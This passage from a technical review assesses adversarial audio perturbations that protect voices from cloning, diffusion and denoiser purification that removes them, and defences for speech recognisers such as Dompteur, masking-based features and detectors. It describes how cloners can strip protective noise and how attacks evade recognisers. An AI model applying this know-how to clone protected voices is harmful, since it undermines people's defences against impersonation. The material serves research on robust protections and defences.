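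The neural denoiser undid most of the damage to pronunciation, but the similarity stayed near the 0.25 limit. Some of that remaining protection may come from the denoiser, since denoising can distort a voice. Zhang and colleagues do not report a test on denoised but unprotected recordings, which would have separated the denoiser's effect from that of the protection.

Their playback test does include this comparison. They played ten clips through a laptop's loudspeaker and recorded them on phones about a metre away. Playback alone reduced the similarity of GPT-SoVITS clones made from unprotected speech to 0.49, from the usual 0.69. With protection, the similarity fell to 0.07 and the word error rate rose from 17% to 73%.

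This is good evidence that the protection can survive a real room, but it doesn't show that inaudible noise can. Listeners had rated the protected clips well below the originals. The speech reached 46 dBA against a background of 22 dBA. If the perturbation was 18.5 dB weaker than the speech, the average for the whole collection, it arrived at about 27 dBA, still louder than the background.

Zhang and colleagues argue that protected speech only needs to be usable, even if listeners can distinguish it from the original. In their view, a cloner who notices the noise still cannot remove it effectively. This depends on the cloner's tools, and they did not test against diffusion-based purification, a stronger method.

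### Purifying speech before cloning it

In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three protection methods, AntiFake, AttackVC and Voice Guard, against a cloner who purifies the recordings first. Voice Guard, by Li and colleagues, keeps its noise near the masking threshold.

Diffusion purification buries the perturbation in random noise and then removes all the noise together. At each of several steps, the program computes

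xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ z

where z is fresh random noise and βₜ is a small number that sets how much to add. A network trained on clean speech then reverses the steps one by one. With too few steps, some of the perturbation remains. With too many, the details of the voice disappear as well, and the network fills in generic speech. Fan and colleagues describe the output of existing purifiers as muffled.

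They added a second network to restore the lost detail and trained it to turn purified clean recordings back into the originals. This works without any examples of protected speech because protected and clean recordings are much alike after purification. The network also receives the average spectrum of each speech sound in the sentence, so the cloner needs a transcript.

The next table shows the share of clones that speaker recognisers accepted as the real person, with results from two recognisers in each cell. WaveGuard uses simple transformations such as filtering and compression, and AudioPure is an existing diffusion purifier.

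| Protection | No purification | WaveGuard | AudioPure | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15% / 16% | 16% / 11% | 40% / 45% | 66% / 76% |
| AttackVC | 11% / 11% | 32% / 22% | 73% / 78% | 75% / 86% |
| Voice Guard | 4% / 4% | 26% / 13% | 66% / 71% | 72% / 83% |

Before protection was added, every test clip had produced clones that fooled at least one recogniser. Purification made cloning work again for most of them. In a listening test with 20 people, clones made from purified speech also sounded more like the original speaker than clones made from protected speech did.

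Voice Guard gave the strongest protection before purification but lost most of it afterwards. AntiFake kept more, which might suggest that masked noise is easier to remove. AntiFake's averages include two cloning systems that it was not designed for. On the other four, which were also used to test Voice Guard, one recogniser accepted about 4% of clones of speech protected by either method before purification. After purification with AudioPure, it accepted 39% for AntiFake and 67% for Voice Guard.

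Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking. AntiFake computes its perturbation against several voice encoders at once, which could make the perturbation harder to remove. AttackVC, which doesn't use masking, held up worst against AudioPure. Voice Guard's recordings had a PESQ below 2 in Xu's tests, so its noise wasn't clearly fainter than AntiFake's.

Fan and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of loudness. Using AttackVC, they varied the size of the perturbation and the number of purification steps, and found that larger perturbations generally needed more steps. Louder noise therefore forces the cloner to discard more of the voice. But the second network recovers much of the lost detail, and it improved the results at every perturbation size they tried.

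In another test, the protector prepared for the purifier, much as the attackers above prepared for room acoustics. Recognisers still accepted over 80% of the clones. This result is less conclusive because the protector could only approximate the purifier's gradient. The test also covered only AttackVC and one cloning system.

### Noise tied to the voice

*SpeechShield*, a 2026 project by Liu, Dong and colleagues (not the Liu and colleagues who attacked speech translation), tries to make the noise hard to separate from the voice. The paper first tests three earlier protections on one speaker. Clones trained on recordings protected by the most effective method had a word error rate of 91.2%, which fell to 31.9% when the recordings were first processed with the Demucs denoiser. For the other two methods, the rates were only 26.1% and 27.3% before denoising, so there was little protection to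 remove.

The fall from 91% to 32% is close to the fall from 97% to 34% that Zhang and colleagues found for VITS with a neural denoiser. Liu and colleagues report that the clones sounded like the speaker again and regard the protection as removed, while Zhang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the low similarity that remained.

Liu and colleagues explain the failure by where the noise was. The earlier methods left the pitch and the harmonics largely intact, and a denoiser can use these to reconstruct the rest of the voice. SpeechShield therefore aims its noise at the harmonics. The program estimates the pitch of each frame, finds the bins at multiples of that pitch and computes

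loss = −log((1/L) Σₗ Σₖ M(bₖ(l), l))

Here M is the spectrum's magnitude, bₖ(l) is the bin of the k-th harmonic in frame l, and L is the number of frames. Lowering this loss adds energy at the harmonics. That alone wasn't enough, because Demucs could still reconstruct the harmonics from speech patterns learned in training. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second loss that spreads noise more evenly between the harmonics, mainly from about 300 to 3,500 Hz, the range of the first three vocal resonances.

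Masking only partly suits this plan, because the masking threshold is highest at the harmonics and lower in the gaps between them, especially for high voices, whose harmonics are further apart. The noise that makes the voice hardest to reconstruct may therefore also be the easiest to hear. Liu and colleagues claim that their defence is more robust than earlier ones, and their only requirement for the sound is that the speech remain natural and easy to understand.

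### Noise that listeners are meant to hear

*SceneGuard* (Sang and Liu, 2025) protects recordings with audible noise. Sang and Liu argue that imperceptible noise sits in the same weak parts of the signal that codecs and denoisers remove. The added noise can be audible as long as it suits the scene, because people accept, for example, traffic noise in a recording made on a street.

Their program identifies the scene, picks a matching background recording n and adds it to the speech:

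x′(t) = x(t) + γ m(t) n(t)

The method adjusts the overall strength γ and a mask m(t), which varies between 0 and 1 over time, to make a speaker recogniser's summary of the voice less like the original. The speech must stay 10 to 20 dB stronger than the noise.

The protection is weak. The similarity between a protected recording and its original fell from 1.000 to 0.945, compared with 0.968 for plain Gaussian noise. Sang and Liu stress that the effect is statistically significant, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, but statistical significance doesn't show that an effect is large enough to matter. The p-value also can't be right, because they used a permutation test with 10,000 shuffles, which cannot give a value much below one in 10,000.

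SceneGuard used its protected recordings as samples for a system that clones a voice without training, but did not train a cloning system on them. The clones' similarity to the original voice fell from 0.618 to 0.588. In comparable tests on seven systems, E2E-VGuard, by Zhang and colleagues, reduced the average similarity from about 0.60 to 0.16. The two kinds of noise were about equally strong, since E2E-VGuard's average SNR of 18.5 dB is within SceneGuard's range, and the PESQ quality scores were also close (1.95 and 2.03). For a similar loss of quality, noise computed against voice encoders protected far better than street sounds did.

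Sang and Liu's main claim is that processing maintains or strengthens the protection. Their evidence is that the similarity in this test fell from 0.937 without processing to 0.90 after MP3 compression, 0.75 after a simple denoiser and 0.69 after conversion to a sampling rate of 8 kHz. But they compared processed, protected speech with unprocessed originals. Conversion to 8 kHz removes everything above 4,000 Hz, which makes even unprotected speech less like its original. Without results for clean speech processed in the same way, these figures cannot show how much of the protection survived.

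The argument that denoisers preserve sounds that suit the scene is also doubtful, since many denoisers are designed to remove traffic and crowd noise from speech. Sang and Liu did not test a neural denoiser.

### How much of the trade-off is measured

Qin and colleagues and Ettenhofer and colleagues each made masked perturbations to attack speech recognisers, with and without training them to survive simulated rooms. In both studies, listeners noticed the robust ones far more often. These results come from two particular programs, and a better search might find quieter perturbations that also survive.

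The effect of masking itself on robustness is less clear. When Qin and colleagues added a masking penalty, their attack's success rate in simulated rooms fell from 63% to 50%. When Ettenhofer and colleagues replaced an energy penalty with a masking penalty, the average word error rate in simulation fell from 37% to 26%, which means the attack worked better. The masking penalty also allowed about 16 times as much noise power, so the comparison did not test fainter noise.

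In voice protection, researchers have mostly assumed that making the noise harder to hear also makes it less likely to survive processing. Zhang and colleagues removed their masking and energy penalties and found that the word error rate of GPT-SoVITS clones rose from 66% to 90%, so keeping the noise quiet had reduced protection somewhat. But they measured this before any compression or denoising. Fan and colleagues varied the size of a perturbation and then purified it, but they used a method without masking and did not ask listeners whether they could hear the noise.

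Schwarzer and colleagues' attack on denoisers also suggests that faint noise is not always easy to remove, although each perturbation worked only on the denoiser it was computed for. At the same loudness, noise may find it harder to survive an unknown process than a known one, but most of the comparisons above vary both the loudness and whether the process was known.

An experiment could separate them by making the same protection at several masking offsets, with and without including the later processing in the search. The researchers would then compress, denoise and purify every version, along with the clean recordings, before cloning the voices. Listeners would also need to judge which protected recordings sounded the same as the originals.

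## Defences that use the same model of hearing

An MP3 encoder removes some masked noise as a by-product of compression, and a speech recogniser can do the same on purpose. If the recogniser ignores everything people cannot hear, an attacker can influence it only with audible sound. *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2021) proposes applying this idea to the detection of wake words, the phrases that activate a voice assistant. A computational model of the auditory cortex would process the sound first, so that a perturbation would have to change the speech noticeably to affect the detector. Other defences use the masking threshold, calculated much as attackers calculate it.

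### Recognisers react to sound that people cannot hear

Eisenhofer and colleagues trained Kaldi, the toolkit that Schönherr and colleagues had attacked, on about 81 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. They then filtered the test recordings, deleting every time-frequency bin below the masking threshold. Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%, although people should hear little or no difference between the original and filtered recordings.

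Wu and Rajan (2021), in *Catch Me If You Can*, used the same masking effect to attack speech recognisers. They left the maskers in a recording unchanged and altered the components that the maskers hide, either raising them to the masking threshold or deleting them. Neither method requires knowledge of the recogniser. On 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, raising the hidden components changed 95% to 97.5% of the transcripts from DeepSpeech, Sphinx and Google's commercial recogniser, and deleting them changed 91% to 95.5%.

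Because a single changed word was enough to count, the word error rates are more informative. Wu and Rajan report rates between 38% and 50% for 200 recordings from Common Voice, so the changes did serious damage.

It is less certain that the changes were inaudible. Wu and Rajan judged this by PESQ, without listeners, and the average scores were only 3.22 for raising and 3.13 for deleting. Their description also does not make clear whether deletion spared all audible components. They call everything that is not a masker a maskee, and say deletion is faster because raising requires calculating the masking threshold. Without that threshold, a program cannot identify which components are hidden. If deletion removed audible components too, that might be one reason it did so much more damage here than in the Kaldi experiment, along with the different recognisers and recordings.

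Both experiments show that faint components affect recognisers' output, but not that accurate recognition requires them. Deletion leaves gaps in the spectrum that were absent from the recogniser's training data, and these gaps may cause errors. When Eisenhofer and colleagues trained Kaldi on recordings with the same deletions, its word error rate was 6.50%, close to the original 5.90%.

### Dompteur

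This retrained recogniser is the core of Dompteur, which Eisenhofer and colleagues named after the French word for "tamer". Before recognition, the program compares the level S of each bin with the masking threshold H and computes

M = 0 if S ≤ H + Φ, otherwise M = 1

It multiplies the bin by M, which deletes it or leaves it unchanged. The margin Φ works in the opposite direction to an attacker's masking offset. Raising it deletes more of the signal, including sounds that people can hear. (By the formulas used earlier, a margin of 12 dB would delete even the strongest peaks. Dompteur still recognises speech at that setting, so its thresholds must be lower or use a different scale.)

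A second filter removes frequencies outside the speech band. Eisenhofer and colleagues tried several bands and chose 200 to 7,000 Hz because it gave the fewest errors, although it is wider than their estimate of the voice's range. With this filter alone, the word error rate fell from 5.90% to 5.55%. The difference is only about 20 words in 42 minutes of test speech, and they picked the best of three trained models for each setting, so the improvement may be due to chance.

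With both filters and Φ = 0, the word error rate was 6.10%. It rose only to 6.33% when the retrained model received ordinary recordings with the masking filter switched off. The model had evidently learned to rely mostly on the audible parts of speech. At Φ = 14 dB, the error rate was 7.83%, about a third more errors than ordinary Kaldi makes.

### An attacker who knows about the filters

A defence that works only while it is secret offers little security. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore gave their simulated attacker full access to Dompteur, including its filters, and set no limit on the noise. The attacker tried to make Dompteur transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as the same short sentence. For each recording, the researchers kept the least noisy successful attack from four runs.

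The noise was measured by segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the average of the SNRs, in decibels, of the 16 ms segments. When this average is below zero, the noise is typically stronger than the speech.

| Recogniser | Successful attacks out of 50 | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with masking | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
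| Dompteur, Φ = 3 dB | 50 | 0.9 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 dB | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 13 dB | 2 | −13.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 dB | 0 | – |

The paper's main claim is that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. That is the difference between 8.71 dB for the masked attack on Kaldi and −15.62 dB for the attack on Dompteur at Φ = 12. The −15.62 dB figure is an average of two recordings, because the other 48 attacks failed. At Φ = 0, where the filter removes only what the model of hearing predicts to be inaudible, every attack succeeded and the difference was 5.4 dB.

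Most of the protection therefore comes from deleting sounds that people can hear. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a margin of at least 12 dB against a fully informed attacker, and report that this raises the word error rate by at least 1.82 percentage points.

Dompteur's filter at Φ = 0 probably has so little effect because it compares the combined level of speech and noise in each bin with the masking threshold, and removes only the bins that fall below it. In the earlier example of a 70 dB masker at 1,000 Hz, the threshold in that bin was 61.6 dB. Noise of 55 dB in the same bin would be inaudible, but the masker keeps the combined level well above the threshold, so the filter passes the bin with the noise still in it.

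Music hides adversarial noise better than speech does. At Φ = 6, 45 of 50 attacks using music as the carrier succeeded, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 16.0 dB. At Φ = 12, three attacks succeeded, and their noise was still weaker than the music, with a ratio of 1.9 dB.

### Whether people hear the attack

Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for a MUSHRA listening test. The test used two sets each of speech, music and birdsong. Each set contained the original, a deliberately noisy anchor, a masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, and attacks on Dompteur with margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB. The researchers used a control question to exclude anyone who could not tell the anchor from the original.

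Differences between the versions explained about 77% of the variation in listeners' ratings. From this, the researchers conclude that Dompteur makes attacks clearly audible. But the percentage covers all six versions, including the clean original and an anchor built to sound worse than every attack. Those two would produce large differences in ratings even if the four attacks sounded alike, so the percentage alone does not show how much worse the attacks on Dompteur sounded than the one on Kaldi.

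At the strongest margin, listeners would almost certainly notice the noise, because the segmental SNR shows that it has many times the power of the speech. The speech clips were probably the only two successes at Φ = 12, and the test provides less evidence about weaker margins.

### A higher cost for the attacker

Dompteur cannot prevent attacks altogether. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that an attacker with no limit on the noise can replace the whole recording with a spoken command, which the recogniser will act on as it would any other speech. They aim to make the attack noticeable, which protects people only if somebody is listening and treats the noise as suspicious.

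Ideally, an attacker would have to change the recording so much that people could hear the hidden command itself. Eisenhofer and colleagues regard Dompteur as a first step towards this, but they warn that their failed attacks prove little about other recordings or better attack methods.

Someone who wants to clone a protected voice could use the same filter to delete the bins below the masking threshold, or train a cloning system on recordings filtered this way. Filtering would remove protective noise from the weak bins but leave it in the strong ones. This is an inference from how the filter works, because Eisenhofer and colleagues tested it only on speech recognition.

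### Masking in newer recognisers

Shah and Raj (2024), in *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, built masking into more modern recognisers. These recognisers usually receive a log mel spectrogram, the logarithm of the energy in each mel band. Shah and Raj instead calculated a masking threshold with formulas similar to those of Qin and colleagues, deleted everything below it and trained the recogniser on what remained.

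Researchers have also tried a method that needs less computation, called the "difference of gammatones". For each frequency, the program takes the output of a filter shaped like those in the ear and subtracts the output of a wider filter centred on the same frequency. Strong sound at nearby frequencies then reduces the response to a weak component, much as it does in the auditory system. The method needs no masking threshold and takes no more computation than the usual features.

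They tested the recognisers with Qin and colleagues' masked attack on ten LibriSpeech recordings. The table gives results for a network with 13 million parameters. A lower SNR means the attack needed more noise, and a higher error rate on the target sentence means it succeeded less well.

| Features | SNR of the attack | Error rate on the target sentence | Error rate on difficult clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
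| Log mel spectrogram | 21.3 dB | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Log spectrum | 15.0 dB | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| Spectrum with masking | 10.8 dB | 19.1% | 7.9% |
| Gammatone filters | 15.2 dB | 13.2% | 5.6% |
| Gammatone filters with masking | 10.1 dB | 7.4% | 6.3% |
| Difference of gammatones | 8.6 dB | 0.0% | 6.2% |

Features with masking forced the attacker to add 10 to 11 dB more noise than the log mel spectrogram did. But about 6 dB of that came from dropping the mel bands, since the features without masking also did much better than the log mel spectrogram. The two rows with gammatone filters isolate the effect of masking best, and they differ by 5.1 dB. Dompteur's gain at Φ = 0 was almost the same as this difference, although the noise measures and recognisers were different.

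Ten recordings are too few for precise estimates. The 19.1% for the spectrum with masking may also be misleading, because Shah and Raj suspect that the abrupt deletions spoil the gradients the attack follows. If so, a better attack might succeed more often. They ran no listening test, but they expect noise at 8.6 dB to be very noticeable.

Masking helped less against an attack designed only to cause errors, with its noise limited by SNR. Against this attack, gammatone filters did about as well with masking as without it, and the difference of gammatones did best.

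Other recent defences often use simpler processing. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) lists compression, smoothing, added noise and band-pass filtering among the methods for protecting speaker recognisers. Only some of the compression methods use a model of masking.

*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) tests two defences, a low-pass filter and a simple form of compression, neither of which uses a masking threshold. The tests use a small English version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and an attack that plays a 0.64-second sound before the speech to stop Whisper from transcribing it. The study subtracts the errors that each defence causes on clean speech, a control that several voice-protection tests lack. It describes the low-pass filter as potentially effective.

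### Random noise shaped by masking

Instead of deleting the places where an attacker can hide noise, a defender can fill them with other noise. Mendes and Hogan (2020), in *Defending Against Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples Using Proportional Additive Gaussian Noise*, do this before the recording reaches the recogniser. If θ is the masking threshold in a bin, expressed as an amplitude, their program draws a random number from a normal distribution with

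mean = 3kθ and standard deviation = kθ

and adds it to the bin's amplitude, leaving the phase unchanged. The constant k sets the strength. At k = 1/6, nearly all the random numbers lie between zero and θ. The noise is thus strongest where the speech could hide a strong perturbation.

They tested the defence against Qin and colleagues' masked attack and compared it with MP3 compression and with rounding each sample to the nearest multiple of 256. All figures are word error rates.

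| Defence | Attacker's sentence | Original sentence, after an attack | Clean recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 132.4% | 14.6% | 6.4% |
| Rounding | 134.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| Masking-shaped noise | 135.3% | 19.4% | 3.1% |

All three defences stopped the recogniser from producing the attacker's sentence. The shaped noise did the least harm to clean recordings but was the worst at recovering the original words. Since plain rounding also defeated the attack, the results do not show that a defence needs a model of hearing. They fit the earlier evidence that processing the audio easily disrupts masked perturbations unless the attacker designs them to survive it.

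The method comes with no guarantee, unlike some defences for images. Those defences classify many copies of an image with different random noise and take the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies gives that answer, no perturbation with an L2 norm below σ × q(p) can change it, where q is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Mendes and Hogan explain that such guarantees suit faint perturbations spread evenly over an image, not ones that are strong wherever masking allows.

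By a rough calculation, such a guarantee would cover far less noise than masking can hide. Suppose it applied to the spectrum of a ten-second recording, with amplitudes measured in units of θ. With σ = 0.2 and p = 99.9%, it would cover perturbations with a norm of up to about 0.6, equivalent to noise at 60% of the threshold in a single bin and none elsewhere. A perturbation at the threshold in all 300,000 or so bins has a norm of about 550. Overlap between bins changes these numbers somewhat, but not enough to close the gap.

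Mendes and Hogan expect random noise to be harder for an attacker to prepare for than MP3 compression or rounding, which always change a recording in the same way. They did not test this, although in their conclusion they describe the defence as difficult to counter even for an attacker who knows about it. Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms were also random, and they still found perturbations that often worked, although the noise was much more audible. The same might happen with this defence.

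*Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) also adds random noise, but in mel bands, and then rebuilds the speech with a neural network. Schwarzer and colleagues found that plain Gaussian noise only partially protects speech denoisers.

### Detection from high frequencies

A system can also try to detect a perturbation and reject the recording. Nielsen and Tan (2022) looked for perturbations at high frequencies, where speech is usually weak and added noise stands out (*Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*).

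Mel filters are poorly suited to detecting adversarial perturbations because they are widest at high frequencies. Nielsen and Tan reversed the filters' order so that the narrow ones covered the highest frequencies. They then used a small neural network to classify half-second segments of sound as perturbed or unperturbed, based on the logarithm of the energy in each filter.

They used two attacks, one by Carlini and Wagner and one by Alzantot and colleagues. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector gives a perturbed clip a higher score than a clean one. A detector that guesses at random would have an AUC of 0.5.

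| Trained on | Tested on | Mel filters | Reversed mel filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Carlini and Wagner | 0.941 | 0.980 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Alzantot and colleagues | 0.576 | 0.946 |
| Alzantot and colleagues | Alzantot and colleagues | 0.983 | 0.991 |
| Alzantot and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner | 0.527 | 0.672 |

Reversing the filters helped most against attacks that were not in the detector's training data, but the last row shows that the detector could still do poorly on them.

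With reversed filters, their detectors for Carlini and Wagner's attack reached an AUC of 0.993 on the parts of recordings without speech and 0.944 on the speech itself. Masking explains the difference, since the noise is easier for both detectors and listeners to pick out when no speech covers it.

Background noise can remove the advantage of reversed filters. With noise 10 dB below the speech, their AUC was 0.980 on a bus but 0.562 in a kitchen, where the noise had a much flatter spectrum. Ordinary mel filters did better in the kitchen, at 0.692.

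A high AUC also does not guarantee a usable alarm. An hour of sound contains about 7,000 half-second clips, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about 70 false alarms an hour. Combining the scores of neighbouring clips could reduce this, but Nielsen and Tan did not test it.

Neither of their attacks uses a model of hearing. Perturbations that follow the energy of the speech would probably be harder to detect this way, though this is untested. Noise kept 15 dB below the speech in a band raises the band's level by only about 0.1 dB, far less than speech varies. A perturbation confined to low frequencies would leave the high bands unchanged, so a detector would have to measure the lower bands instead.

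Real perturbations may be easier to detect than they appear from these figures, because penalty methods leave some noise above the masking threshold, and a detector trained on masked attacks might find other traces of the perturbation.

Wu and Rajan used WaveGuard as a detector. It transforms a recording slightly and checks whether the transcript changes. Its AUC was 0.67 for Carlini and Wagner's attack but only 0.52 to 0.56 for changes to masked components. WaveGuard does not examine high frequencies in particular, so this result is only indirect evidence of how well Nielsen and Tan's method would detect masked noise.
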